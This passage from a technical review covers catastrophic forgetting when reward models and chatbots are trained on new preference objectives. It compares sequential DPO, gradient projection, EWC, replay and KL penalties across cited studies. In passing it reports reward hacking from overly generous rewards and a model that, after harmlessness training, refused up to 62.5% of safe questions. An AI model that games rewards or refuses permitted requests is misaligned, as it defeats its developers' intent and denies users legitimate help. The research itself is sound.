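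### When a new rule contradicts the old data

The zero-loss check assumes that the demonstrations show behavior worth keeping. In the separate Ant analysis, 22,810 of the 26,594 demonstrated states broke at least one limit. If a developer protects every demonstrated state, no patch centered on one can pass, because even a narrow patch lowers the reward at its center. Malomgré and Simoens therefore let these patches lower the reward on demonstrated states that break a limit. The reward on the 3,784 compliant states stayed the same to three decimal places.

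That result covers only 14% of the original data, so it doesn't show perfect preservation. The other 86% contains most of what the demonstrations show about how to run. A patch can't lower the reward for a state's speed without also lowering it for the balance and leg movements in the same state. The old goal and the new rule may also conflict directly. With the original reward model, evaluations with more speeding tended to have higher returns (correlation 0.70). Developers have to decide whether "preserved" refers to the old rewards, the robot's running style or its return, since an update can keep one and lose another.

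A reward model's ranking of two behaviors can be reversed by raising the reward for one or lowering the reward for the other. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to a handwritten reward from people's preferences. Where the handwritten reward already matches a person's choice, their training loss pulls the correction toward zero. Where it doesn't, they favor lowering the reward for the rejected behavior, because most known failures come from rewards that are too generous. They relax this bias over time in case the assumption is wrong.

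Whether a patch raises one answer's score or lowers the other's can affect behavior outside the pair. In the home-repair example, the brisk light-switch answer scores 1.8 and the careful one 0.8. Suppose a third answer, which only tells the user to call an electrician, scores 1.2. Raising the careful answer to 1.9 gives it the highest score. Lowering the brisk answer to 0.7 also puts the careful one ahead of it, but the electrician answer then scores highest. A developer who can only lower scores would have to patch that answer too, along with any other that still outscores the careful one.

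## Language models trained on one preference objective after another

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. With no reward model to patch or freeze, a developer adds an objective by training the same model on another set of pairs. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the objective the model learned first. The model lost much of that objective in some cases and improved on it in others.

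### The reward inside a language model

DPO starts from the exact solution for a policy trained on a reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Any trained chatbot therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that training made more likely. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the scores of two answers. DPO puts the remaining margin into the usual loss for a preference pair. If $q(y)$ stands for the fraction in the formula, an answer's new probability divided by its starting one, the loss for a pair in which people prefer answer A to answer B is

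$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{q(A)}{q(B)}\right).$$

In the picture-hanging example, training with $\beta = 0.5$ raised the probability of the short answer from 60% to 96.8% and lowered that of the history lesson from 39% to 3.1%. The implied margin is $0.5 \times (\ln\frac{96.8}{60} - \ln\frac{3.1}{39}) \approx 1.5$, the same as the reward model's in that example. Training a chatbot with DPO on new pairs resembles updating a reward model, and developers can test the margins of old pairs as they would for a reward model.

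The likeness is limited because a separate reward model can change without affecting the chatbot until someone retrains it, whereas in DPO the same weights produce both the scores and the answers. The margin also compares only two answers. If the short answer fell from 60% to 30% and the history lesson from 39% to 1%, the implied margin would still be about 1.5, but the chatbot would give some other answer 69% of the time.

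Implicit rewards also depend more on exact wording than separate reward models do. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and separate reward models from the same language models, with the same preference pairs and loss. The preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. DPO raises the probability of particular words, which can lower the probability of synonyms that would fit in the same place. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code, the implicit reward models did as well as the separate ones or better. A result about DPO may therefore not carry over to a separate reward model, especially if the test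 reworded the answers.

### Four pairs of objectives in both orders

Bhandari and colleagues took two objectives from each of four public datasets:

- HH-RLHF has separate pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, with less than 1% of prompts in common.
- HelpSteer2 rates answers on several qualities, from which they chose verbosity and coherence.
- PKU-SafeRLHF also covers helpfulness and harmlessness, but many of its harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, so the signal is much stronger.
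- UltraFeedback rates instruction-following and honesty, which often favor the same answer.

Eight runs, each with one random seed, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then on the other, covering both orders. Training updated only low-rank matrices, which had about 1% as many parameters as the full model. Each stage made one pass through its data, which ranged from about 2,000 pairs for HelpSteer2 to as many as 9,000 for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

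During training, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for each stage was the model at the start of that stage. For testing, Bhandari and colleagues always used the original model $\pi_0$ instead. The choice matters because implicit rewards add up across stages:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_2}{\pi_0} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}.$$

In one run, the harmless margin was 0.93 after the first stage and 0.71 after the second. Measured against the first-stage model, those figures would have been 0 and −0.22, and a reader could not have told from them that most of the original gain remained.

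Their accuracy measure is also relative to the original model. It is the share of test pairs on which the trained model favors the preferred answer more strongly than the original did, so the original scores 50% by definition. A pair can count as wrong even if the trained model still gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

### What happened to the first objective

The table shows how the model did on the first objective before and after training on the second.

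| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
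| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, the helpful margin fell by 68.8% after harmlessness training, while the harmless margin fell by only 23.6% in the reverse order. Training on one objective hurt the other even when the model had not yet been trained on the other. Harmlessness training alone lowered helpful accuracy to 38.1%, well below the original model, and helpfulness training alone lowered harmless accuracy to 41.1%. The second stage therefore started from a worse point, but it raised its own margin by about as much as the same training did when it came first (0.79 compared with 0.73 for helpfulness).

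Training on harmlessness first left the model about two percentage points better at each objective. That difference is too small to justify recommending an order, given one run per order and 1,000 test pairs.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, training on helpfulness preserved the harmlessness learned earlier and raised its margin. The two objectives overlap in this dataset. When the model trained on helpfulness first, its harmless accuracy rose to 73.5%, more than its helpful accuracy. Harmlessness training then doubled the average helpful margin but lowered helpful accuracy by almost ten points. The average rose because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on others, so a developer who tracked only that average would have missed the drop in accuracy.

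Both UltraFeedback runs improved on the first objective, but the two objectives overlap heavily. Honesty training alone raised instruction-following accuracy to 85.8%, slightly higher than instruction-following training did, so the second stage was close to further training on the first objective. These runs also used smaller batches and therefore took more steps per stage (875, versus about 281 for HH-RLHF), which probably explains part of their large margins.

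### Pairs that moved in opposite directions

Bhandari and colleagues also followed each test pair separately. They measured how much higher the model's average log probability per token (a word or part of one) was for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. They divided the pairs into quarters by the size of this margin after the first stage. A positive change in the table means the second stage strengthened the earlier preference.

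| First objective, then second | Pairs that gained | Change in weakest quarter | Change in strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 39.3% | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 47.5% | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 60.9% | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 43.1% | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 51.3% | +0.02 | +0.06 |
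| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 71.8% | +0.03 | +0.15 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 80.8% | +0.11 | +0.81 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 78.3% | +0.02 | +1.03 |

In the second row, the average margin fell by only 0.013, but this small change combines gains in nearly half the pairs with losses in most of the others. When harmlessness followed helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the strongest helpfulness preferences weakened most, while on UltraFeedback the strongest preferences gained most.

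Sorting can produce some of these patterns by itself. Pairs that score unusually high on one measurement tend to fall back on the next, and unusually low ones tend to rise, as in the fourth row. This effect can't explain the UltraFeedback results, where training seems to have stretched the existing margins.

In the verbosity run, the total margin fell, but 61% of pairs gained. These results use different measures. The main results add up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, while the pair-level results divide that sum by the answer's length. Suppose a preferred answer has 400 tokens and a rejected one has 100, and training lowers the average log probability per token by 0.01 for the long answer and 0.03 for the short one. The difference in total log probability falls by 1, while the difference per token rises by 0.02. A developer should therefore choose the measure before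 the update, because choosing it afterward can determine the result.

The paper doesn't report how many pairs went from a positive margin to a negative one. These changes are called negative flips, and the FlipGuard method tries to limit them.

### Nearly perpendicular updates

During the second stage, Bhandari and colleagues periodically compared the current gradient with the gradient of the first objective on a fixed batch of pairs. The average cosine similarity in the eight runs was between −0.007 and +0.028, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. They would have pointed in opposite directions if the second objective had worked directly against the first. The second stage also moved the low-rank weights by 4.5% to 16.1% of their length, in a direction nearly perpendicular to their first-stage values.

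Preferences still changed. Bhandari and colleagues think gradual drift, unequal signal strength or the absence of the earlier data explains this better than direct opposition, though they call the evidence suggestive.

It may be weaker than that, because the measure also failed to detect strong agreement. On UltraFeedback, the second stage raised the first objective's margin by 7 to 8, so its steps clearly helped that objective, yet the cosines were only +0.004 and −0.001. This may be because a gradient from a small batch is mostly noise. If the part that is consistent across batches makes up a tenth of each gradient's length, two exactly opposed objectives would have an expected cosine of only $0.1 \times 0.1 \times (-1) = -0.01$. Comparing two batches from the same objective would have shown how much noise shrinks the cosine, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

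### What this means for gradient projection

*HPSv3++* removes the part of each new gradient that conflicts with the old data. When the cosine between the new and old gradients is −0.007, that part is 0.7% of the new gradient's length, and when the cosine is positive, the method removes nothing. Removing the conflicting part works if the damage comes from the direct effect of each step on the average old loss. If the damage comes from curvature, or from individual pairs that the average gradient hides, the projected step does nearly as much damage as the original. Bhandari and colleagues did not train with projection, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

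*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee, et al., 2026) shows how curvature could cause training on a new objective to damage earlier behavior. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero. Its old behavior depends only on $b$, with a loss of $b^2/2$, and the new loss is $-a - ab$. The first step changes only $a$, so it looks safe. But as $a$ grows, the new loss also pushes $b$ upward. After a short training time $t$, $a$ is about $t$, $b$ is about $t^2/2$, and the old loss is about $t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies the old loss by about 16.

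A projection computed once at the start would not prevent this, because there is nothing to remove at that point. A projection recomputed at every step detects the conflict almost as soon as $b$ begins to move. Springer and colleagues prove the fourth-power growth only for models where the new loss bends training toward sensitive weights in this way, and they could not measure that bending in real models because it takes too much computation. Their simpler measure, the overlap between a weight change and the sensitive directions, mostly separated harmful from harmless training data when they updated all the weights, but did not clearly separate them with low-rank adaptation, the method used in the DPO study.

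Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, provide evidence that projection can help in practice. They trained chatbots on safety data and removed everything in each gradient that lay along two reference directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. Unlike *HPSv3++*, their method removed these parts even when they would have improved the old abilities. With ordinary DPO, Llama-3.1-8B's score on an instruction-following test fell from 67.3% to 41.2%, but with projection it fell only to 63.8%. Projection also reduced the safety gain. The score on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, rose from 56.6% to 85.9% with projection and to 97.7% without it.

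Recomputing the directions also mattered. On a test of short factual questions, DPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 3.3% to 1.6%. With projection, the model scored 3.4% when Sun and colleagues recomputed the directions every five steps, but only 1.5% when they never recomputed them. These scores are very low, so they only modestly support Springer and colleagues' warning about one-time projections.

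The near-perpendicular gradients in the DPO study are also weak evidence about training a full model. Bhandari and colleagues measured them only on the added low-rank matrices, and gradients on the frozen weights could conflict. Even for the added matrices, the angle depends partly on how each pair is scaled, which is arbitrary. Multiplying one matrix in a pair by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves the model's answers the same but can change the angle.

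### Answers the model writes itself

Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed answers and never had the trained models write new ones. A model can be good at scoring answers but unable to generate correct ones. Razin and colleagues trained an implicit reward model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly but generated no correct routes.

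Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested generated answers in an earlier study, *Sequential Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama 2 on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, using data they had altered to include many refusals. After the second stage, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with plain sequential DPO refused between 30.5% and 62.5% of 200 safe questions, depending on how long they trained it.

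Their own method, SPO, refused none. It changes the loss for the second stage to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\phi_2 - \alpha\beta\,\phi_1\big),$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the changes in the pair's log-probability margin during the first and second stages. The new term makes training push harder on a pair if the first objective also favors the preferred answer, and more gently if it doesn't. The best policy under this loss is the one for a weighted sum of the two rewards, with a weight of $\alpha$ on the old one. Developers need the old models' probabilities but no old preference pairs. As in any weighted sum, preservation has a price. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred SPO's answers to those of plain sequential DPO on about 80% of helpfulness questions but only about 41% of harmlessness questions.

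With the unaltered data, Lou and colleagues trained on harmlessness first and helpfulness second. SPO gave a better answer than plain sequential DPO on about 76% of harmlessness questions, which suggests that sequential DPO had lost some harmlessness. Bhandari and colleagues, who also used PKU-SafeRLHF data, saw the harmless margin rise with the same training order. Lou and colleagues' result makes that rise less reassuring but doesn't directly contradict it, because the base models and datasets were not identical and Lou and colleagues compared two finished models instead of one model before and after.

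Losses of earlier learned behavior can also grow when training continues past the two stages that Bhandari and colleagues studied. In an artificial test, Lou and colleagues marked the preferred answers for each of four objectives with a different special word. After four rounds of plain sequential DPO, the model used the fourth word in 99.7% of its answers, but the first, second and third in only 10.7%, 1.3% and 0%. With SPO, each word appeared in at least 64.7% of answers, and half of the answers contained all four.

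### LifeAlign's loss and memory

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a longer, more realistic sequence and also graded newly written answers. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on six tasks in turn, including general instructions, harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness. Their method replays old pairs, uses a new loss and edits each task's weight update.

The loss multiplies the DPO loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident:

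$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)^2 \log \sigma(m),$$

where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. With ordinary DPO, a pair with a margin of −1.5 pushes on its margin about 4.5 times as hard as one with a margin of +1.5. With the new loss, it pushes about 56 times as hard, so pairs that the model already ranks well have little influence.

This works only if old pairs have large margins when they reappear in training. Li and colleagues make this possible by defining the margin relative to the unadapted model. If they used the latest model as the reference, every pair would start each task with a margin of zero, and the loss would not differ between old and new pairs.

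After each task, the method takes the change in the low-rank matrices and keeps only the main directions, which together account for 90% of its squared size. It then halves the part that lies in the space of earlier updates and adds the result to the model. For example, if all earlier updates lie along the first of two directions, a new update of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(1.5, 4)$. The formula halves this part whether it opposes or reinforces the earlier updates, although Li and colleagues treat it as a conflict.

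A language model graded the answers against reference answers. The table shows the average change in score on earlier tasks from the end of training on each one to the end of the sequence, and the final average score over all six tasks.

| Method | Change on earlier tasks | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| EWC: penalty on changing important weights | −11.8 | 46.2 |
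| O-LoRA: penalty on overlap with earlier updates | −18.3 | 48.7 |
| GEM: one gradient constraint per earlier task | −10.5 | 45.2 |
| L2P: learned prompts | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| Replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six tasks trained together | – | 57.0 |

LifeAlign performed as well as joint training on all the data. L2P forgot nothing but learned so little that its final score was the lowest. O-LoRA had the largest drop on earlier objectives, even though it is designed to keep new updates perpendicular to earlier ones. This fits the finding that perpendicular updates can still change earlier behavior.

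Most of the improvement came from editing the updates. With replay alone, the change on earlier tasks was −7.0. Adding only the new loss brought it to −4.5, while adding only the editing step brought it almost to zero. If the updates had been nearly perpendicular, as in the DPO study, halving their overlap would have changed almost nothing. So either these updates overlapped more, perhaps because each task began with supervised fine-tuning at a learning rate 20 times higher, or the benefit came mostly from dropping the minor directions. The ablation removes both operations together, so it can't separate their effects.

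The advantage also depended on the base model. On Mistral-7B, LifeAlign lost 1.7 points on earlier tasks and finished only 0.7 points ahead of replay. Even on Qwen, where LifeAlign had the best average, its final harmlessness score was 54.4, compared with 61.8 for EWC.

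## Whether continued training of a language model erases earlier skills

A chatbot can lose old skills even if its reward model stays the same. Researchers can isolate this loss by using a fixed program to compute the reward, such as one that compares a final answer with the correct number. Any loss then comes from the chatbot's own training. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning erases even under these conditions.

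### Learning a new task from the model's own answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They taught Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. They also taught a robot model to pick up a can in simulation. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the two methods at equal success on the new task. They measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks for the language model and a drawer task for the robot.

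Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on earlier skills hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new skill only with a loss of earlier skills, most sharply in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each training method moves the model. Suppose a model solves a problem by approach A 40% of the time and by approach B 10% of the time, and fails the other 50%. Reinforcement learning with a reward that accepts both approaches removes the failures but keeps the ratio of A to B, so A rises to 80% and B to 20%. Supervised examples from another model might all use B, which would have to rise from 10% to 100% to match them. The KL divergence from the old policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ in the first case and $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ in the second. They prove that, in an idealized setting, reinforcement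 learning ends at the fully successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the old one.

In a small image classifier trained to tell even digits from odd ones, drift on the digits, measured as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, explained 96% of the variation in how much accuracy the classifier lost on pictures of clothing, whichever training method was used. Various measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, drift on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

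The training algorithm seems to matter less than the answers the model learns from. A classifier trained with supervised learning on the correct labels closest to its existing predictions forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, training the model to imitate its own correct answers did about as well as full reinforcement learning.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning across several tasks and model families, and identified learning from the model's own answers as a main reason. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), however, found that drift in the outputs of the same 3-billion-parameter model did not fully predict forgetting. With reinforcement learning, the model kept more of its internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

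### Five new tasks in a row

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. One used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so the model may have already seen similar material. Luo, Wang and colleagues chose recent datasets and trained Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, on five tasks in turn: medical images, finding the shortest route, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts.

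The table shows results, in percent, for the version with 4 billion parameters. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and GSPO is a variant of it. CPO is the researchers' method, which protects selected weights. The average drop covers the first four tasks and is measured from the end of training on each task to the end of the sequence.

| Method | Routes, just after training | Routes, at the end | Average drop | 11 other benchmarks |
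|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | – | 59.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 5.7 | 28.1 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 46.1 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 53.9 | 32.7 | 8.2 | – |
| GSPO | 85.9 | 43.2 | 17.7 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 83.6 | 73.7 | 3.0 | 64.3 |

With GRPO, the model ended up worse at finding routes than before any training, when it scored 20.8%. Most of the loss came in the geometry stage, which cut its score from 46.1% to 11.0%. Route finding accounts for more than half of the average drop with GRPO and GSPO, so the typical loss was much smaller. The last column conflicts most directly with *RL's Razor* because it shows that reinforcement learning also weakened abilities the model had before the sequence began.

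Still, in both studies, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues found this with both GRPO and GSPO, but their comparison is uneven because the supervised models learned from answers alone, while the reinforcement learning models reasoned before answering.

### Drift on new prompts and drift on old ones

GRPO's optional KL penalty measures drift on the current task's prompts. Luo and colleagues conclude that it restricts learning without reliably improving retention. Their figures are more favorable to the penalty, which reduced the average drop from 13.6 to 8.2 points in this model and from 14.5 to 8.1 in a smaller one. But both models also learned less with the penalty, and final accuracy rose from 48.5% to 52.2% in the first but fell from 44.3% to 42.3% in the second.

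Luo and colleagues argue that a penalty should measure drift on the old prompts instead. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy before the update, $\pi$ the policy after it, and the old task's reward varies by at most $B$, they prove that

$$\big|J_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{old}}) - J_{\text{old}}(\pi)\big| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi\big)},$$

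where $J_{\text{old}}$ is the expected reward on the old task. With a reward of 0 or 1 and an average divergence of 0.02 per answer, the success rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points. This is only an upper limit, since a model can reword all its answers and still get them right.

The expectation is over old prompts, so drift on new prompts can approximate it only if the two tasks are close enough for the model to change in similar ways on both. A model's geometry answers could change only slightly while its route directions get much worse. Similarly, a penalty computed only on Nerdy prompts would not have measured the spread of goblins into ordinary conversations. How close the tasks must be is not yet known, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the relationship between forgetting and task similarity as unquantified.

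This objection is only part of the explanation, because digits and clothing are also dissimilar tasks, yet drift on the digits predicted forgetting of the clothing very well. The likely reason is that Shenfeld and colleagues compared many runs with the same starting model, new task and old test, and the runs that drifted further on the digits had probably changed more in general. Drift on the new task may therefore help a developer choose between two versions of the same update, but it doesn't show how much the update will damage another skill. Luo and colleagues don't report how well drift would have predicted the losses in their own sequence.

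They also describe *RL's Razor* as crediting the KL penalty in part for the low drift, but its main experiments did not use one. In that paper, Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the low drift to the model learning from its own answers.

### Problems solved and then lost in one run

A model can also lose skills without a change of task. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual prompts while training an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on reasoning problems with GRPO. Accuracy leveled off after about 100 steps, but the number of previously solved problems that the model now got wrong kept rising. By step 450, the model had solved about 500 validation problems at least once, but it now got roughly 190 of them wrong.

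Luck probably accounts for part of that number. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten tests, and a 70% chance of failing the next test, even if it never changes. Qin and colleagues therefore also used a stricter standard, counting a training problem as mastered only when all sampled answers were correct. When they returned to mastered problems, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) contained both correct and wrong answers. Luck affects this figure too, because a model with a constant 95% success rate gets eight out of eight right only about two-thirds of the time.

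GRPO does not protect problems the model has already mastered. It scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the average for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are correct, they all get zero, and the problem has no influence on the weights. Other problems continue to change those weights, and GRPO can correct any resulting loss of skill only if the mastered problem comes up again after the model has started to fail it.

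Qin and colleagues added a review queue of some mastered problems, which supplied about 2% of training prompts, with newly generated answers each time. Problems that the model still solved every time left the queue, and the others went back in. This reduced the number of lost problems from about 190 to 155 and raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.1%. When randomly chosen earlier prompts were reviewed instead, accuracy was 62.9%.

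A controlled comparison gives the clearest evidence that timing matters. Starting from the same saved model, the researchers reviewed the same mastered problems either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below the level achieved with immediate review. Review reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Of the problems that had left the queue by step 200, the model later failed every attempt at 11.5%, compared with 15.3% of the same problems under ordinary GRPO.

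### Elastic weight consolidation

Some methods try to prevent forgetting without returning to old problems at all. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced in 2017, makes it costly to change the weights that matter most for an old task. After training on that task, developers save the weights $\theta^{\text{old}}$ and estimate an importance $F_i$ for each one. They then train on the new task with the loss

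$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2.$$

*EWGN* (2025) compares the penalty to springs that hold the weights near their old values, with stiffer springs for more important weights. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the new task pulls on each of two weights with a constant force of 1, the weight with importance 10 moves by 0.1 and the one with importance 0.1 moves by 10.

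The importance $F_i$ is the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log probability of an answer with respect to that weight. The KL divergence between the old and new models on old prompts is zero before the update and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is also zero. For small changes, the divergence is therefore approximately quadratic, with the Fisher information as its curvature. This means EWC approximates a KL penalty on old prompts without needing those prompts during the new training.

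EWC's approximation gets worse as the weights move further from their old values, and it treats each weight separately. If an old answer depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does no harm, but EWC penalizes it. Raising both by that amount does twice as much damage as EWC estimates. In the digit experiment, weight changes scaled by Fisher information explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting. In the LifeAlign comparison, EWC lost more on earlier tasks than plain sequential training did.

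Estimating $F_i$ for a large model also takes a lot of compute. *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models* (2024) applies EWC when training on human preferences, but replaces the Fisher information with a measure of how much each weight moved during the earlier training. Similarly, after each task, CPO marks the 2.5% of weights in each matrix that moved most and penalizes the absolute size of any later change to them. A squared penalty hardly resists small changes, even though many of them can add up.

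Accuracy depended on both which weights Luo and colleagues protected and how they protected them. Final average accuracy in the five-task sequence was 55.9% without protection, 56.2% with randomly chosen weights protected, 57.4% with a squared penalty and 67.3% with CPO. They did not report results for one model trained on all five tasks together. As *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) points out, low forgetting alone does not show that sequential training matches joint training.

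### Old prompts and replay

A developer who still has old prompts can apply the KL penalty directly by running both the model being trained and a frozen copy of the old model on them. At each position, the penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. The developer adds the average difference to the loss on the new task. This requires old text but no labels.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training and uses the ordinary loss on them. For a reward model, this means pooling past preference pairs with the new ones. OpenAI trained InstructGPT by combining reinforcement learning with continued training on general text. Phan, Yang and colleagues at Meta later used a similar method for reasoning models in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026). They found that training a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model only on reasoning rewards lowered its performance on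 a perception task by 7%. When they mixed in general data and gave less weight to objectives that had stopped improving, performance rose to about 2% above the original model's.

Data from earlier training may be private, lost or too large to reuse. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the model generate replacement text. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model, sampled text from it, and used that text for replay or for the KL penalty.

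The first test used a tiny model with 2 million parameters. It learned to add three-digit numbers, reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed with ordinary training, but self-generated replay eliminated the forgetting.

A KL penalty greatly reduced forgetting in larger models. Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and then on mathematics. A KL penalty on self-generated text protected the old abilities as well as one on the real training data. Low-rank adaptation learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning, even though it freezes the original weights.

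They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model wrote text resembling its original training data, such as articles and Python code. When training included a KL penalty on this text, the model kept nearly all its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

### When self-generated replay fails

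The method fails when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, then taught it Spanish. Whatever penalty they used, it improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. This may matter in practice because some released models were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. With too strong a penalty, small or heavily trained models never reached the target for the new language.

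The loss also matters when the replay text comes from another source. For Llama, the KL penalty worked just as well on training data from OLMo 3, another model, but ordinary replay of this data caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Ordinary replay trains the model to predict the actual words of the text, so it teaches the model another new dataset. The KL penalty has no effect until the model's predictions start to change. On text that the model wrote itself, the two losses push the model in the same direction on average, though the KL penalty is less noisy.

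Most of these experiments trained models with at most 46 million parameters on a single new task. The Llama tests measured knowledge, not tone or refusals, and documents sampled from the model may contain few examples of either. A developer who wants to preserve a chatbot's tone and refusals would probably have to add conversations to the replay data.

### What carries over to reward models

A reward model outputs a score and not text, so it can't write its own replay data. But a chatbot could write answers to old prompts, and a frozen copy of the old reward model could score them. The KL penalty then applies to pairs of answers. If the old model gives the first answer a probability $p$ of winning and the new model gives it $q$, the penalty is

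$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The penalty depends only on reward margins. If a margin shrinks from 1.5 to 0.1, the penalty rises from 0 to about 0.19, even though the ranking stays the same. As in any preservation set, the pairs should include answers from the newly trained chatbot and leave out rankings the update is meant to reverse.

EWC needs only a loss and its gradients, so it can be applied to a reward model unchanged. But for a preference pair, the Fisher information contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.045 at a margin of 3. EWC would therefore give the least weight to the rankings the old model was most confident in, as gradient projection with an averaged reference does.

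The advantage of reinforcement learning does not directly apply to reward models, because they usually learn from fixed labels rather than their own outputs. However, a reward model that keeps training on its old pairs may be less prone to the turnover that Qin and colleagues found, because the usual loss, unlike GRPO, still gives a small gradient on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

All of this is inferred from other kinds of model, because the reward-model updates in *HPSv3++* and at Meta had no comparison version trained without protection against forgetting. No published experiment seems to have compared EWC, a KL penalty on old pairs, and replay with generated answers on the same reward model. No one has shown whether drift on new preference pairs predicts errors on old ones, or how much spare capacity a reward model has.

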